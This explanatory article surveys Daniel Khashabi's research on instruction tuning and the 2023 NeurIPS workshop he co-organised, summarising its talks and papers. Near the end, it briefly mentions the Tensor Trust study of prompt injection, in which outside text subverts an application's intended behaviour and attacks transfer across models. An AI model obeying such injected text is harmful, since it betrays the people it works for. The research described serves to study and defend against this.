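# Daniel Khashabi's role in workshops and tutorials on instruction tuning

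## What is instruction tuning, and what had Khashabi done on it before the workshop?

Instruction tuning is a stage in building an AI assistant. Developers take a language model that can already produce fluent text and train it further on written instructions paired with good responses, across many tasks, so that it does what people ask. Daniel Khashabi, an assistant professor of computer science at Johns Hopkins University, co-wrote three early papers on the method. In December 2023 he was one of five organisers of the first Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following, held at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference.

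Khashabi received his PhD from the University of Pennsylvania in 2019, according to the Maryland Language Science Center's notice for a talk he gave in April 2023 (*CLIP Colloquium*, 2023). He was then a postdoctoral fellow at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, until he moved to Johns Hopkins in 2022.

### From predicting text to answering a request

A pretrained language model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in documents gathered largely from the internet. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

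OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a post about the same work, gives an example in which the request was to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The post shows GPT-3 replying with four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, the tuned version, began its answer "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting what would come next if the request were text on "a random webpage". On a webpage, such a line could easily belong to a list of similar ones.

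The simplest remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers give the model many requests paired with good answers and train it to produce those answers. The goal is instruction following, the ability to carry out written requests, including ones unlike those seen in training.

OpenAI added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores how good a response is. Finally, they trained the tuned GPT-3 to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of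 the full GPT-3, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time.

OpenAI suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Outsiders had no good way to check which ingredient mattered, because InstructGPT was proprietary and OpenAI did not release its training data. Khashabi and his co-authors used public data and had started their work before InstructGPT appeared.

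### Tests on tasks a model has never seen

Khashabi came to the subject from question answering. While at the Allen Institute, he gave a talk for the Information Sciences Institute in California, *Leave No Question Behind!*, in which he presented UnifiedQA, a single model that could handle multiple-choice questions, yes-no questions and two other formats. UnifiedQA was still limited to answering questions, whereas a person can read the instructions for an unfamiliar job and do it.

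Cross-task generalisation is a model's ability to do well on kinds of task that were absent from its training data. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) defined it formally in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. Each task *t* has a written instruction *I_t* and a set of inputs with correct outputs. Guided only by the instruction, the model *M* must produce the correct output *y* for an input *x*, so *M(I_t, x) = y*, and no test task may also be a training task. Swaroop Mishra of Arizona State University, then an intern at the Allen Institute, led the paper, and Khashabi is the second of its four authors.

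People who build language datasets often pay crowdworkers to write the questions and answers, and give them detailed instructions. The team collected these instructions from nine datasets, two of which Khashabi had led in 2017 and 2018, and split them into single steps (one set of instructions had 19). The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, had 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. Independent annotators who worked from the instructions got more than 96% of a sample right, so the instructions were clear enough for people.

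In the main experiment, the researchers trained BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order. BART scored 13 without instructions and 32 with them. Versions of BART trained on each task's own examples averaged 66, a rough ceiling. Training on more tasks improved the score on unseen tasks, but only if the input included the instructions.

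The paper also reports that BART beat GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times larger, by 32 to 24. But the full instructions included examples of wrong answers, which seem to have lowered GPT-3's score sharply. Without those examples, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART 35. GPT-3 also led 33 to 17 when the researchers kept every question-writing task out of BART's training. BART's gain from 13 to 32 doesn't depend on the comparison with GPT-3, and other groups found much the same thing. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called it a consistent finding that tuning models on many tasks with instructions improves their performance on held-out tasks.

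Sixty-one tasks, mostly involving questions and answers, are a narrow base for claims about tasks in general. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection in *Super-NaturalInstructions* to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages, and studied how well models generalise across that wider range. Eighty-eight people responded to a public call for contributions, including students who took part as a class project. One or two other contributors reviewed each task, typically over four to six rounds.

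Yizhong Wang and Mishra are joint first authors of the paper, which has forty authors in all. Khashabi is listed last, a position that in this field usually goes to a senior researcher guiding the project. Hannaneh Hajishirzi of the University of Washington, listed next to last, also guided it, and she presented the dataset as her own lab's work in an April 2023 talk at the University of Illinois.

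The team set aside 12 categories for testing, with 119 tasks in English and 35 in other languages, and removed from training any task that shared source data with them. For the English track, they tuned T5, a publicly available model with 11 billion parameters, on the remaining 757 tasks and named the result Tk-Instruct. It scored 62.0 on the unseen English tasks, compared with 52.1 for InstructGPT, which was 16 times larger, and an estimated ceiling of 74.3.

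The more useful finding was that the score rose by roughly the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the number of training tasks by a fixed factor. Extra examples of the same task stopped helping at about 64 per task. A smaller T5 trained on all 757 tasks did about as well (48.0) as a 3-billion-parameter one trained on 128 (48.4). This was good news for a university group without OpenAI's computing budget, because more varied data could partly make up for a smaller model.

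Super-NaturalInstructions acknowledges that its tasks lean towards English and short answers. Ouyang and colleagues found a broader mismatch between public collections and what OpenAI's customers asked for. Classification and answering questions about a supplied text made up only about 6% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing made up 46%. When they tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of research tasks, it did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a GPT-3 tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations. They did not test Super-NaturalInstructions, but it drew on the same research datasets.

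### Training data from the model itself

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (December 2022) tried another way to get varied instructions. Human-written instructions were costly, and the people who wrote them tended to stick to popular research tasks. The researchers tested whether an untuned language model could write both instructions and answers well enough to learn from them. Instruction data written by a language model instead of people is called synthetic. Yizhong Wang was again the lead author, Khashabi was sixth of seven, and Hajishirzi was last.

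1. The authors and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with one instruction and one example.
2. A program drew eight instructions from the pool, six from people and two from earlier rounds of the model's output, and put them in a prompt for GPT-3, which continued with new ones.
3. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task or something else, and then wrote examples for it. Normally it wrote the input first and the output second. For classification it wrote the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise nearly all the examples fell under one label. For a task about spotting grammar errors, say, it mostly produced correct sentences.
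4. The program threw out any instruction too similar to an existing one (a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.7 or more, on a scale of 0 to 1), any that mentioned images or graphs, and examples that were duplicates or contradicted each other. The surviving tasks joined the pool, and the cycle began again.
5. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on the final collection of 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

Step 2 relies on an untuned model's tendency to respond to a request by writing more requests, the same tendency that spoiled the moon-landing answer.

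The data was noisy. One author checked a sample of 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Tuning on the data still helped a great deal. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on the 119 unseen English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. The middle column comes from the earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, which put two worked examples in the prompt, and the right-hand column comes from the later one, which gave only the task's definition.

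| Model | Definition and two examples | Definition only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 45.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 after Self-Instruct | – | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 40.8 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | – | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on both | – | 51.6 |

The main result is that GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, nearly matching InstructGPT's. Some of that gain probably came from learning how to respond to an instruction rather than from acquiring new skills. GPT-3 could score 45.0 on the same tasks when it had two examples to imitate, but with only a definition it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop. The gains on this test also levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions, which is much more likely if the model was mostly learning how to respond. OpenAI's remark about unlocking abilities also fits this explanation.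 Self-Instruct attributes the higher scores of models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions to the similar style and formatting of that dataset's training and test instructions. The same similarity must have helped Tk-Instruct when it outperformed InstructGPT earlier.

A second test used tasks less like those in research. The team wrote 252 new instructions on topics such as email, social media and programming, and each instruction's writer rated the models' answers. The Self-Instruct model gave acceptable answers only 5 percentage points less often than the first version of InstructGPT, and it clearly beat GPT-3 models tuned on T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data. Two later versions of InstructGPT did better still. Adding more generated data improved the results up to about 16,000 instructions. When the researchers had the newest InstructGPT rewrite all the outputs in the generated data,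 the score rose another 10 points, so errors in the original data had lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues listed three limits of the method. It probably works best for requests that are common in the pretraining text and may be brittle on unusual ones. It may also work better with large models, which would shut out researchers without much computing power. And a model that learns from its own output could amplify its social biases. The lopsided labels in step 3 were a mild case of this.

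The models in these experiments are now long out of date. Synthetic data has become standard at this stage of training, where human annotation is slow or costly, according to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) extends the original method by having the model reason before it writes each new prompt. Whether a model should write the instructions is less settled. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results from human instructions with model-written responses. The other concern is model collapse, in which successive models trained on machine-made text lose its rarer content and grow repetitive. The usual remedy, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep real human data in the mix.

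## Who organised the 2023 NeurIPS workshop, and what questions did it set?

Qinyuan Ye, Yizhong Wang, Shayne Longpre, Yao Fu and Khashabi organised the 2023 workshop on instruction tuning, according to NeurIPS's *Workshops*, the conference's official listing. ACL's *NeurIPS 2023 Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following* (2023), a copy of the call for papers on a website of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists the same five people as contacts. Wang also led the work on both Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct.

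### The five organisers

Khashabi was the only professor in the group. The other four were PhD students, and all of them had worked on some part of the problem.

Ye was at the University of Southern California. Her best-known work on the subject is *CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021), a challenge in cross-task generalisation published in the same year as Natural Instructions. CrossFit was about learning a new task from a few examples, while Natural Instructions relied mainly on a written description of the task. In her thesis proposal, *Cross-Task Generalization Abilities of Large Language Models*, Ye (2024) argued that people learn a new language task quickly because they draw on earlier ones, and that machines need the same ability to approach general intelligence.

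Khashabi's clearest working link in the group is with Wang, who was at the University of Washington, where Hajishirzi was one of his two advisers. Wang's CV (2024) lists a position as a student researcher at the Allen Institute "with Daniel Khashabi, Pradeep Dasigi" from January 2023, although Khashabi had moved to Johns Hopkins the year before. Wang also gave a guest lecture on instruction tuning in Khashabi's course that spring. After the workshop, they continued to work together on a 2024 test for AI agents that carry out tasks on web pages.

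Longpre was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed or changed parts of a public recipe for instruction tuning to find out why Flan-T5, the model it produced, did 3% to 17% better than earlier work. They found that balancing and enriching the mix of training tasks mattered a great deal, though earlier researchers had paid little attention to either. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues also audited the licences and attribution of AI datasets in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. According to *Shayne Longpre*, a profile by the Federation of American Scientists, he has since led an open letter, signed by more than 350 people, urging AI companies to protect good-faith safety research into proprietary models.

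Fu was at the University of Edinburgh. In December 2022, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published an online essay, written at the Allen Institute, on how OpenAI's GPT models had acquired their abilities. Fu (2023) returned to the question the following May in a Cambridge seminar, *Pretraining, Instruction Tuning, Alignment*, and went through each stage of building a large language model.

### How NeurIPS chose its workshops

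Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues (2023), the four workshop chairs, reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* that they accepted 58 of 167 proposals, about one in three. They recruited 127 reviewers so that every proposal received at least three reviews, then chose the final list themselves. They wanted a balance between research areas, and between theory and applications, and they mentioned that large language models had attracted many strong proposals. The instruction tuning workshop therefore probably faced stiffer competition than the overall acceptance rate suggests.

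*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2023* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023) told reviewers to look for an important and topical problem, good speakers, time for discussion and diversity in several senses. The chairs encouraged junior researchers to take part but wanted some experience in the team. They doubted that any workshop needed more than five or six organisers, and were wary of teams whose members had all recently graduated from one institution. The organisers, four students and a professor from five universities, fitted this advice well, and Wang had also co-chaired a student research workshop in 2020. It is unknown how much this counted, because the chairs did not release the reviews and sent proposers only a short summary with each decision.

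### Why the organisers thought a workshop was needed

The organisers first cited "the prevalence of proprietary models with restricted access", which they thought made an open forum for discussion crucial. The NeurIPS listing mentions OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Bard. As with InstructGPT, outside researchers could study these models' replies but not how the companies had trained them.

At a workshop, people who have rebuilt parts of the process with public data can compare results, and company researchers can discuss whatever their employers allow. This is useful when several groups are guessing at the same undisclosed method, even though a workshop can't make a company publish anything.

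Khashabi had made a similar argument himself in April 2023, before the 31 May deadline for workshop proposals. In the abstract of his talk for the Maryland Language Science Center, he wrote that "market competition pressure" was driving progress in chatbots and that the design choices behind them were often opaque. He thought this left the models prone to problems and inefficiencies, and he wanted to stress the importance of academic research. He went further than the workshop's organisers did in their joint statement, where they complained about restricted access but did not blame competition or say that secrecy makes the models worse.

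At least two of Khashabi's colleagues could have supplied the workshop's first reason as easily as he could. Longpre had just analysed a public training recipe, and Wang was joint lead author of a 2023 paper, *How Far Can Camels Go?*, on how good a model one can build by instruction tuning on open resources.

The second reason was that the organisers wanted to bring together researchers from natural language processing, computer vision, robotics, human-computer interaction and AI safety. They didn't explain what each field would contribute, though some of it is easy to guess. Specialists in human-computer interaction study how people phrase requests and use the answers, which a score for matching words can't capture. People worried about misuse have good reason to care how developers train a model, because one that is better at following instructions may also be better at following harmful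 ones.

### The eight topics

NeurIPS required workshop proposals to list the problems the organisers hoped to see solved. The call for papers lists topics instead, but each topic implies a question.

1. Modelling: what is the best way for a model to learn from instructions and human feedback, and how much computing does it take? RLHF takes more computing than instruction tuning alone, which mattered to university groups.
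2. Data collection: who, or what, should write the training data? The organisers mention crowdsourcing and synthetic data, and Khashabi and Wang had experience of both approaches. They also mention "data democratization", which presumably means getting good data to groups that can't afford to make their own.
3. Evaluation and oversight: how can people tell whether a model is doing what they want, and keep it within limits if it isn't? This topic includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
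4. Engineering and open-sourcing: can people outside the large companies build and run such models, and reproduce each other's results?
5. Applications: can a model follow instructions through a long document or a conversation with many turns, and adapt to the person it is working for? The main tests of Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct had involved one request and one answer.
6. Multimodal and multidisciplinary work: do methods developed for text also work for images, robots, games and art?
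7. Limitations, risks and safety: what can go wrong with a model that follows instructions? The examples are bias, unfairness, false statements and unspecified "safety concerns".
8. Adjacent research: what can other methods add? One is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. It had worked well enough for untuned GPT-3 to be a serious alternative for some purposes.

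Safety research thus fell under both the third of the eight topics, which is about checking and controlling a model, and the seventh, which is about harm. Putting oversight together with evaluation makes sense, because nobody can correct behaviour they can't detect. But the third topic also includes "enforcing guardrails and guarantees for model behaviors", and a guarantee is much harder to achieve than a guardrail, because it would have to hold for every request anyone might type, whereas a guardrail can be a filter that blocks most requests for dangerous information.

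The organisers asked for work on oversight of "existing models". The call doesn't mention how people could supervise later systems whose work they can no longer check, which is the subject of much AI safety research. It also doesn't list the question of whose instructions a model should follow when a user and a developer want different things, even though the NeurIPS listing describes commands as covering a wide range of "needs, preferences, and values". The organisers said the list of topics was not exhaustive, so a paper on either problem would have been eligible.

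### Instructions for text, images and robots

The call is "centering on 'instructions'", whether the result is a paragraph, a picture or a movement. This assumes that the three have enough in common for researchers to learn from each other. The definition that Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues had used for text can be extended to the other two. In *M(I_t, x) = y*, the input *x* could be a photograph, the instruction *I_t* "remove the car", and the output *y* the edited version. A language model can help to interpret the request in each case, which is probably the best argument for treating them together. According to the NeurIPS listing, instruction following based on language models had already worked in image editing and in getting robots to carry out commands.

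Robots fit the definition less well. A robot asked to clear a table makes a series of movements, so there is no single output to compare with a correct answer. Each movement also changes the scene, and therefore the robot's next input. If it drops a glass, it can't undo the mistake. The organisers may have had such cases in mind when they referred to "dynamic environments" in the eighth topic. Khashabi's three papers dealt only with text, so they offered no evidence on whether instruction tuning would transfer to robots.

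### Rules for submissions

The *Call for Papers* (2023) for the Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following invited papers of up to nine pages and extended abstracts of four. Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The workshop was non-archival, so accepted papers would go online but not appear in formal proceedings, and authors could present early work and still publish it at a conference later. The organisers also allowed submissions already under review elsewhere if the other venue's rules permitted it.

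They moved the deadline from 1 to 4 October. NeurIPS required decisions by 27 October, so the reviewers had a little over three weeks.

### What Khashabi did as an organiser

Khashabi was a named organiser and a contact for the call. There is no public account of which of the five organisers wrote the call, chose the topics or invited the speakers. His name comes last in both lists, which on a research paper often indicates the senior author, but that convention doesn't necessarily apply to workshop organisers.

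Khashabi gave no talk at the Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following, but this isn't evidence of how much he did, because the rules set by Lin and colleagues barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshops. Organisers could still introduce the event or moderate a panel. The programme lists 20 minutes of opening remarks, two panels and 10 minutes of closing remarks, but not who gave the remarks or moderated the panels, so Khashabi may have done any or none of these jobs.

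### Proposals for a second workshop

The Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following (2024) proposed a second edition for NeurIPS 2024, with a slightly different rationale. The proposers still objected to restricted access, but they added "limited transparency regarding their training processes". The addition matters because a company can release a model's weights without disclosing the data and methods behind them. The new text also left out the sentence about bringing disciplines together, and with it the mention of AI safety. It still discussed image editing and robots as well as language, and the proposers may have cut the sentence only to shorten the introduction.

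NeurIPS did not accept the proposal. It is not among the 56 workshops, chosen from 204 proposals, that Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) listed in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*. They gave no reasons for individual decisions, but said they couldn't accept all the strong proposals on large language models. They did accept a workshop on fine-tuning, the broader family of methods that includes instruction tuning.

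The Workshop on Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following was then proposed for ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference, with synthetic data as a special theme. The proposers wanted to discuss whether such data makes models' output less varied or leads to model collapse. Self-Instruct had raised similar questions two years earlier. In *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, Sui, Alquier and colleagues announced the 40 workshops they had accepted from 122 proposals. This one isn't among them either, though they did accept one called "Will Synthetic Data Finally Solve the Data Access Problem?".

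It is unconfirmed whether Khashabi was a proposer in either case. The synthetic-data theme fits his earlier work, but by then many other researchers were also working on synthetic data.

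## What did the speakers and papers at the workshop argue?

The day consisted of five half-hour invited talks, two panels, a poster session and ten-minute talks on eight of the accepted papers. Questions that Khashabi had worked on came up repeatedly, especially who should write the training data and how well a model handles unfamiliar requests.

### The invited talks

The accounts of the talks by Tatsunori Hashimoto, Nazneen Rajani, Fei Xia and Sara Hooker are based only on their abstracts, so they describe what the speakers planned to say. Alex Tamkin's abstract is very short, but it points to a study that he discussed.

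Hashimoto, of Stanford University, made a complaint close to the organisers' own in *Empowering instruction following research with language models as simulators*: academic research had lagged behind because it lacked cheap, open and reproducible ways to develop and test these models. His group built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that uses a language model in place of the human annotators who compare responses, at one forty-fifth of the cost of crowdworkers. The group compared eleven models, and those trained with simulated feedback ranked in the same order as those trained with human feedback, so a university group could find out cheaply which training method works best. Hashimoto also planned to discuss where the simulation fails, including which opinions simulated annotators reflect and how consistent they are. A simulator could rank training methods correctly and still misjudge what a particular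 group of people wants.

Rajani, listed under the AI company Hugging Face, compared training data curated by people with data distilled from another AI model. Khashabi had worked on both kinds of data, with Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct. Rajani wrote in the abstract that researchers agreed data quality was important but didn't know how much the mix of tasks, the amount of data or the length of prompts mattered. Rajani promised experiments on these factors but gave no results in the abstract.

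Xia, of Google DeepMind, discussed two ways to connect language models to robots. The first uses affordances, the actions that a robot's surroundings make possible, to limit plans to what the robot can do. In the second, called Language to Reward, the language model turns a request into a scoring rule for movements, and a separate program searches for movements that score well. Robot tasks have no single correct output, and the scoring rule accommodates this because many different movements can earn a high score. The user sees the result immediately and can correct the request.

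Hooker led Cohere For AI, the non-profit research lab of the AI company Cohere. She presented Aya, a year-long open project to build a multilingual model through instruction tuning, with contributors from over 100 countries. The project was meant to improve instruction data coverage for 101 languages. Super-NaturalInstructions had also relied on outside contributors, but its data was skewed towards English.

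Tamkin, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, gave the talk that questioned the workshop's subject most directly. In the abstract of *Beyond Instruction Following* (2023), he proposed to discuss both open problems with "the role of instructions" and a study in which a language model interviews people about what they want.

### The panels and the open forum

The first panel covered techniques and challenges in building instruction-following models. The workshop's programme lists five panellists: Tamkin, Xia, Albert Webson, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and Hyung Won Chung. The NeurIPS page, *Key Techniques, Insights, and Challenges in Building Instruction-following Models*, lists only Tamkin, Webson and Xia. The shorter list may be earlier or incomplete, but neither page explains the difference. Webson and Chung had both worked with Longpre, one of the organisers, on a 2022 paper about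 scaling up instruction tuning.

The second panel was called *Open and Collaborative Strategies for the Large Language Models Adaptation*. NeurIPS and the programme both list Rajani, Hashimoto, Colin Raffel and Hao Zhang for it. Zhang had helped to build Vicuna, an openly available chatbot.

The organisers said the workshop was needed as an open forum in a field full of proprietary models. Yet four of the five invited speakers came from companies or, in Hooker's case, a company's non-profit lab. SambaNova (2023), which sells AI hardware, also listed the workshop on a page about events it sponsored. Having company speakers was not necessarily a problem, because people who build proprietary models know things that outsiders don't. But judging by the abstracts, no speaker planned to explain how Google or Anthropic trained its chatbots. Xia talked about robots, Tamkin presented a study he had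 done while still at Stanford, and neither sat on the panel about open strategies.

The workshop seems to have been more successful as a place to share work that was already open. Hooker's project was public, Hashimoto offered cheap tools for other researchers, and many of the papers came with code or data. But researchers still depended on proprietary models. Two of the three papers discussed in detail below used GPT-4 as a judge, and Tamkin's study used it in place of a human interviewer.

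### What a reward model learns when annotators disagree

A reward model gives each response a single score, even though it learns from comparisons by people who often disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what that score represents. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as their income or the instructions they received.

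Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to everyone else. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But 80% of users vote against it. Each vote records only which response a person preferred, not how strongly, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

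The paper proves that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to the alternatives. This ranking can differ even from a majority vote, as in an invented example with five annotators and three responses.

| Answer | Value to each of three annotators | Value to each of the other two | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
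|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to either alternative. But the reward model ranks B first, because all five annotators prefer B to C. The three who like A could put it first by pretending to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's share to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that real annotators have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences.

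The paper also proves that the reward model ranks responses correctly by average value if disagreement amounts to random noise of the same kind for every response. The ranking can be wrong when some people care far more than others about particular responses, as with the grant. No method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

The researchers' partial remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model had no information about which criterion applied to each comparison. In one version of the method, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the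 researchers combined the two. The drop revealed the conflict between the two criteria without anyone having to label it.

They then gave reward models pairs of responses to prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Another version of the new method reduced this to 13.4% when it scored each response near the bottom of its estimated range, but it judged helpfulness less accurately than the ordinary model (66.2% compared with 68.2%). Without this lower scoring, it preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, so detecting disagreement was not enough by itself. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

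The percentages come from 2023 reward models and may not hold for current ones. The Borda-count result is a proof, so it still applies wherever developers pool people's comparisons the way it assumes.

### How RLHF affects unfamiliar requests and variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, asked what RLHF adds to training on good example answers. They compared three versions of LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters:

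- one trained only on example answers, which for instructions means instruction tuning;
- one that also went through RLHF;
- one that wrote 16 answers after the first kind of training and let a reward model pick the best.

They tested each version on familiar and unfamiliar material, with GPT-4 judging its answers against reference answers. For summarisation, the models learned from Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. For instruction following, both the training data and the familiar test came from a variant of Self-Instruct. One test of unfamiliar material used requests from several public datasets. A harder one used requests with several steps, which often built on each other.

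RLHF beat training on examples alone in every test. This was partly because the RLHF model was already better on familiar material, so the researchers also measured how much each model's performance dropped on unfamiliar material. The two models' drops were similar for summarisation and the easier set of instructions, but the RLHF model's was much smaller on the multi-step requests. This is the most relevant result for a workshop on instruction following, because chatbot users often ask for things the developers didn't anticipate.

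But RLHF also made the model's summaries less varied. The researchers collected 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and measured differences in wording, meaning and logical content. The RLHF model's summaries of the same text were much more alike in wording and meaning, though not in logical content. Its summaries of different texts were also somewhat more alike. Keeping the model closer to its earlier state during RLHF reduced both quality and variety.

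Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in their first tests on instruction following. They suspected that their measures, which were designed for short texts, didn't work on longer answers. Their evidence for a trade-off between generalisation and variety therefore comes from summarisation and doesn't establish one for chatbots in general.

Kirk and colleagues published the paper at ICLR in 2024, and researchers were still working on both parts of it in 2026. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026), Li, Yi and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between results on the training data and on new data. Under certain conditions, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. They present this as theoretical support for the generalisation that others had observed.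 It supports Kirk and colleagues' findings only indirectly, because such bounds usually concern new examples of the same kind as the training data, and the multi-step requests were of a different kind. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), which cites Kirk and colleagues' paper, is about cases where generalisation fails.

The loss of variety has become a research subject of its own. *The Price of Format* (2025) links it to format, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies it in reinforcement learning that uses checkable answers instead of human preferences. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) looks at variety and quality together, which makes sense because a model can easily give varied answers if many of them are bad. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality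 in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) propose training methods meant to preserve both. This work suggests that the problem outlasted the 2023 models, but that it may be a defect of particular training methods rather than an unavoidable tradeoff. Kirk and colleagues had expected it to be partly a defect and partly unavoidable.

### Scoring answers skill by skill

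A single overall score can't show whether a model got its facts wrong or merely wrote too much. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, replaced it with separate scores for 12 skills, including logical correctness, factuality, conciseness and harmlessness. (The lead author is Seonghyeon Ye of KAIST, a South Korean university, and not the workshop organiser Qinyuan Ye.)

The team collected 1,740 test items from 122 datasets. For each item, GPT-4 picked the three skills that mattered most. A human or GPT-4 then scored the model's answer from 1 to 5 on each skill, using a reference answer and a description of what each score means.

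To test whether GPT-4 was a reasonable judge, the researchers had ten people score answers to 200 items. GPT-4's skill-by-skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.680 with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, a modest improvement over 0.641 for a single overall score. Removing the reference answer made a much larger difference, lowering the correlation to 0.516. ROUGE-L, the word-matching measure behind the main results in Khashabi's three papers, had a correlation of only 0.333. It is a fairer measure for the short answers that dominate Super-NaturalInstructions than for FLASK's varied requests, but the result shows why the field was looking for other measures.

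FLASK found that Vicuna and WizardLM, two open models trained on responses written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, nearly matched GPT-3.5 in readability and conciseness but fell well behind in logic and factual knowledge. This fits the evidence from Self-Instruct that a model can learn how to respond without gaining much new ability. In a separate comparison of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, logical skills improved rapidly with size, while readability improved slowly.

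Proprietary models had weaknesses too, with scores for some skills falling by up to half on the 89 hardest items. Those models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method of scoring skills separately can still be used without them, but its results depend on the judge, and Ye and colleagues found bias in both people and GPT-4. People tended to give middling scores, while GPT-4 favoured long answers and its own style.

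### The other five papers

- *Tensor Trust* (2023) used an online game to study prompt injection, in which an outsider's text subverts what an application's designer intended, and found that many attacks also worked on other models.
- *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (2023) presented a model that shows the visual result of an action, though it could invent nonsense for impossible requests, such as turning a table into a sink when someone told a tabletop robot to wash its hands.
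- *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotics Tasks* (2023) used language models to plan for robots that can't see everything they need to know.
- *Self-RAG* (2023) trained a model to decide when to look something up and to criticise its own answer, and *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) still used it as a strong method for comparison.
- Zheng, Dou and colleagues, in *Delve into PPO*, found that limits on how the model may change were the key to stable training with PPO, the algorithm commonly used for RLHF.

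### Is following instructions enough?

Tamkin's talk was based on *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which starts from the fact that people often can't write down exactly what they want. The paper gives the example of someone who asks for articles about tennis, who may want news of professional matches or advice on improving their serve. A model can therefore follow the request perfectly and still choose the wrong articles.

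Their alternative was to have GPT-4 question the user for five minutes, with yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions or invented test cases for the user to judge. The researchers recruited 388 people and studied three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences.

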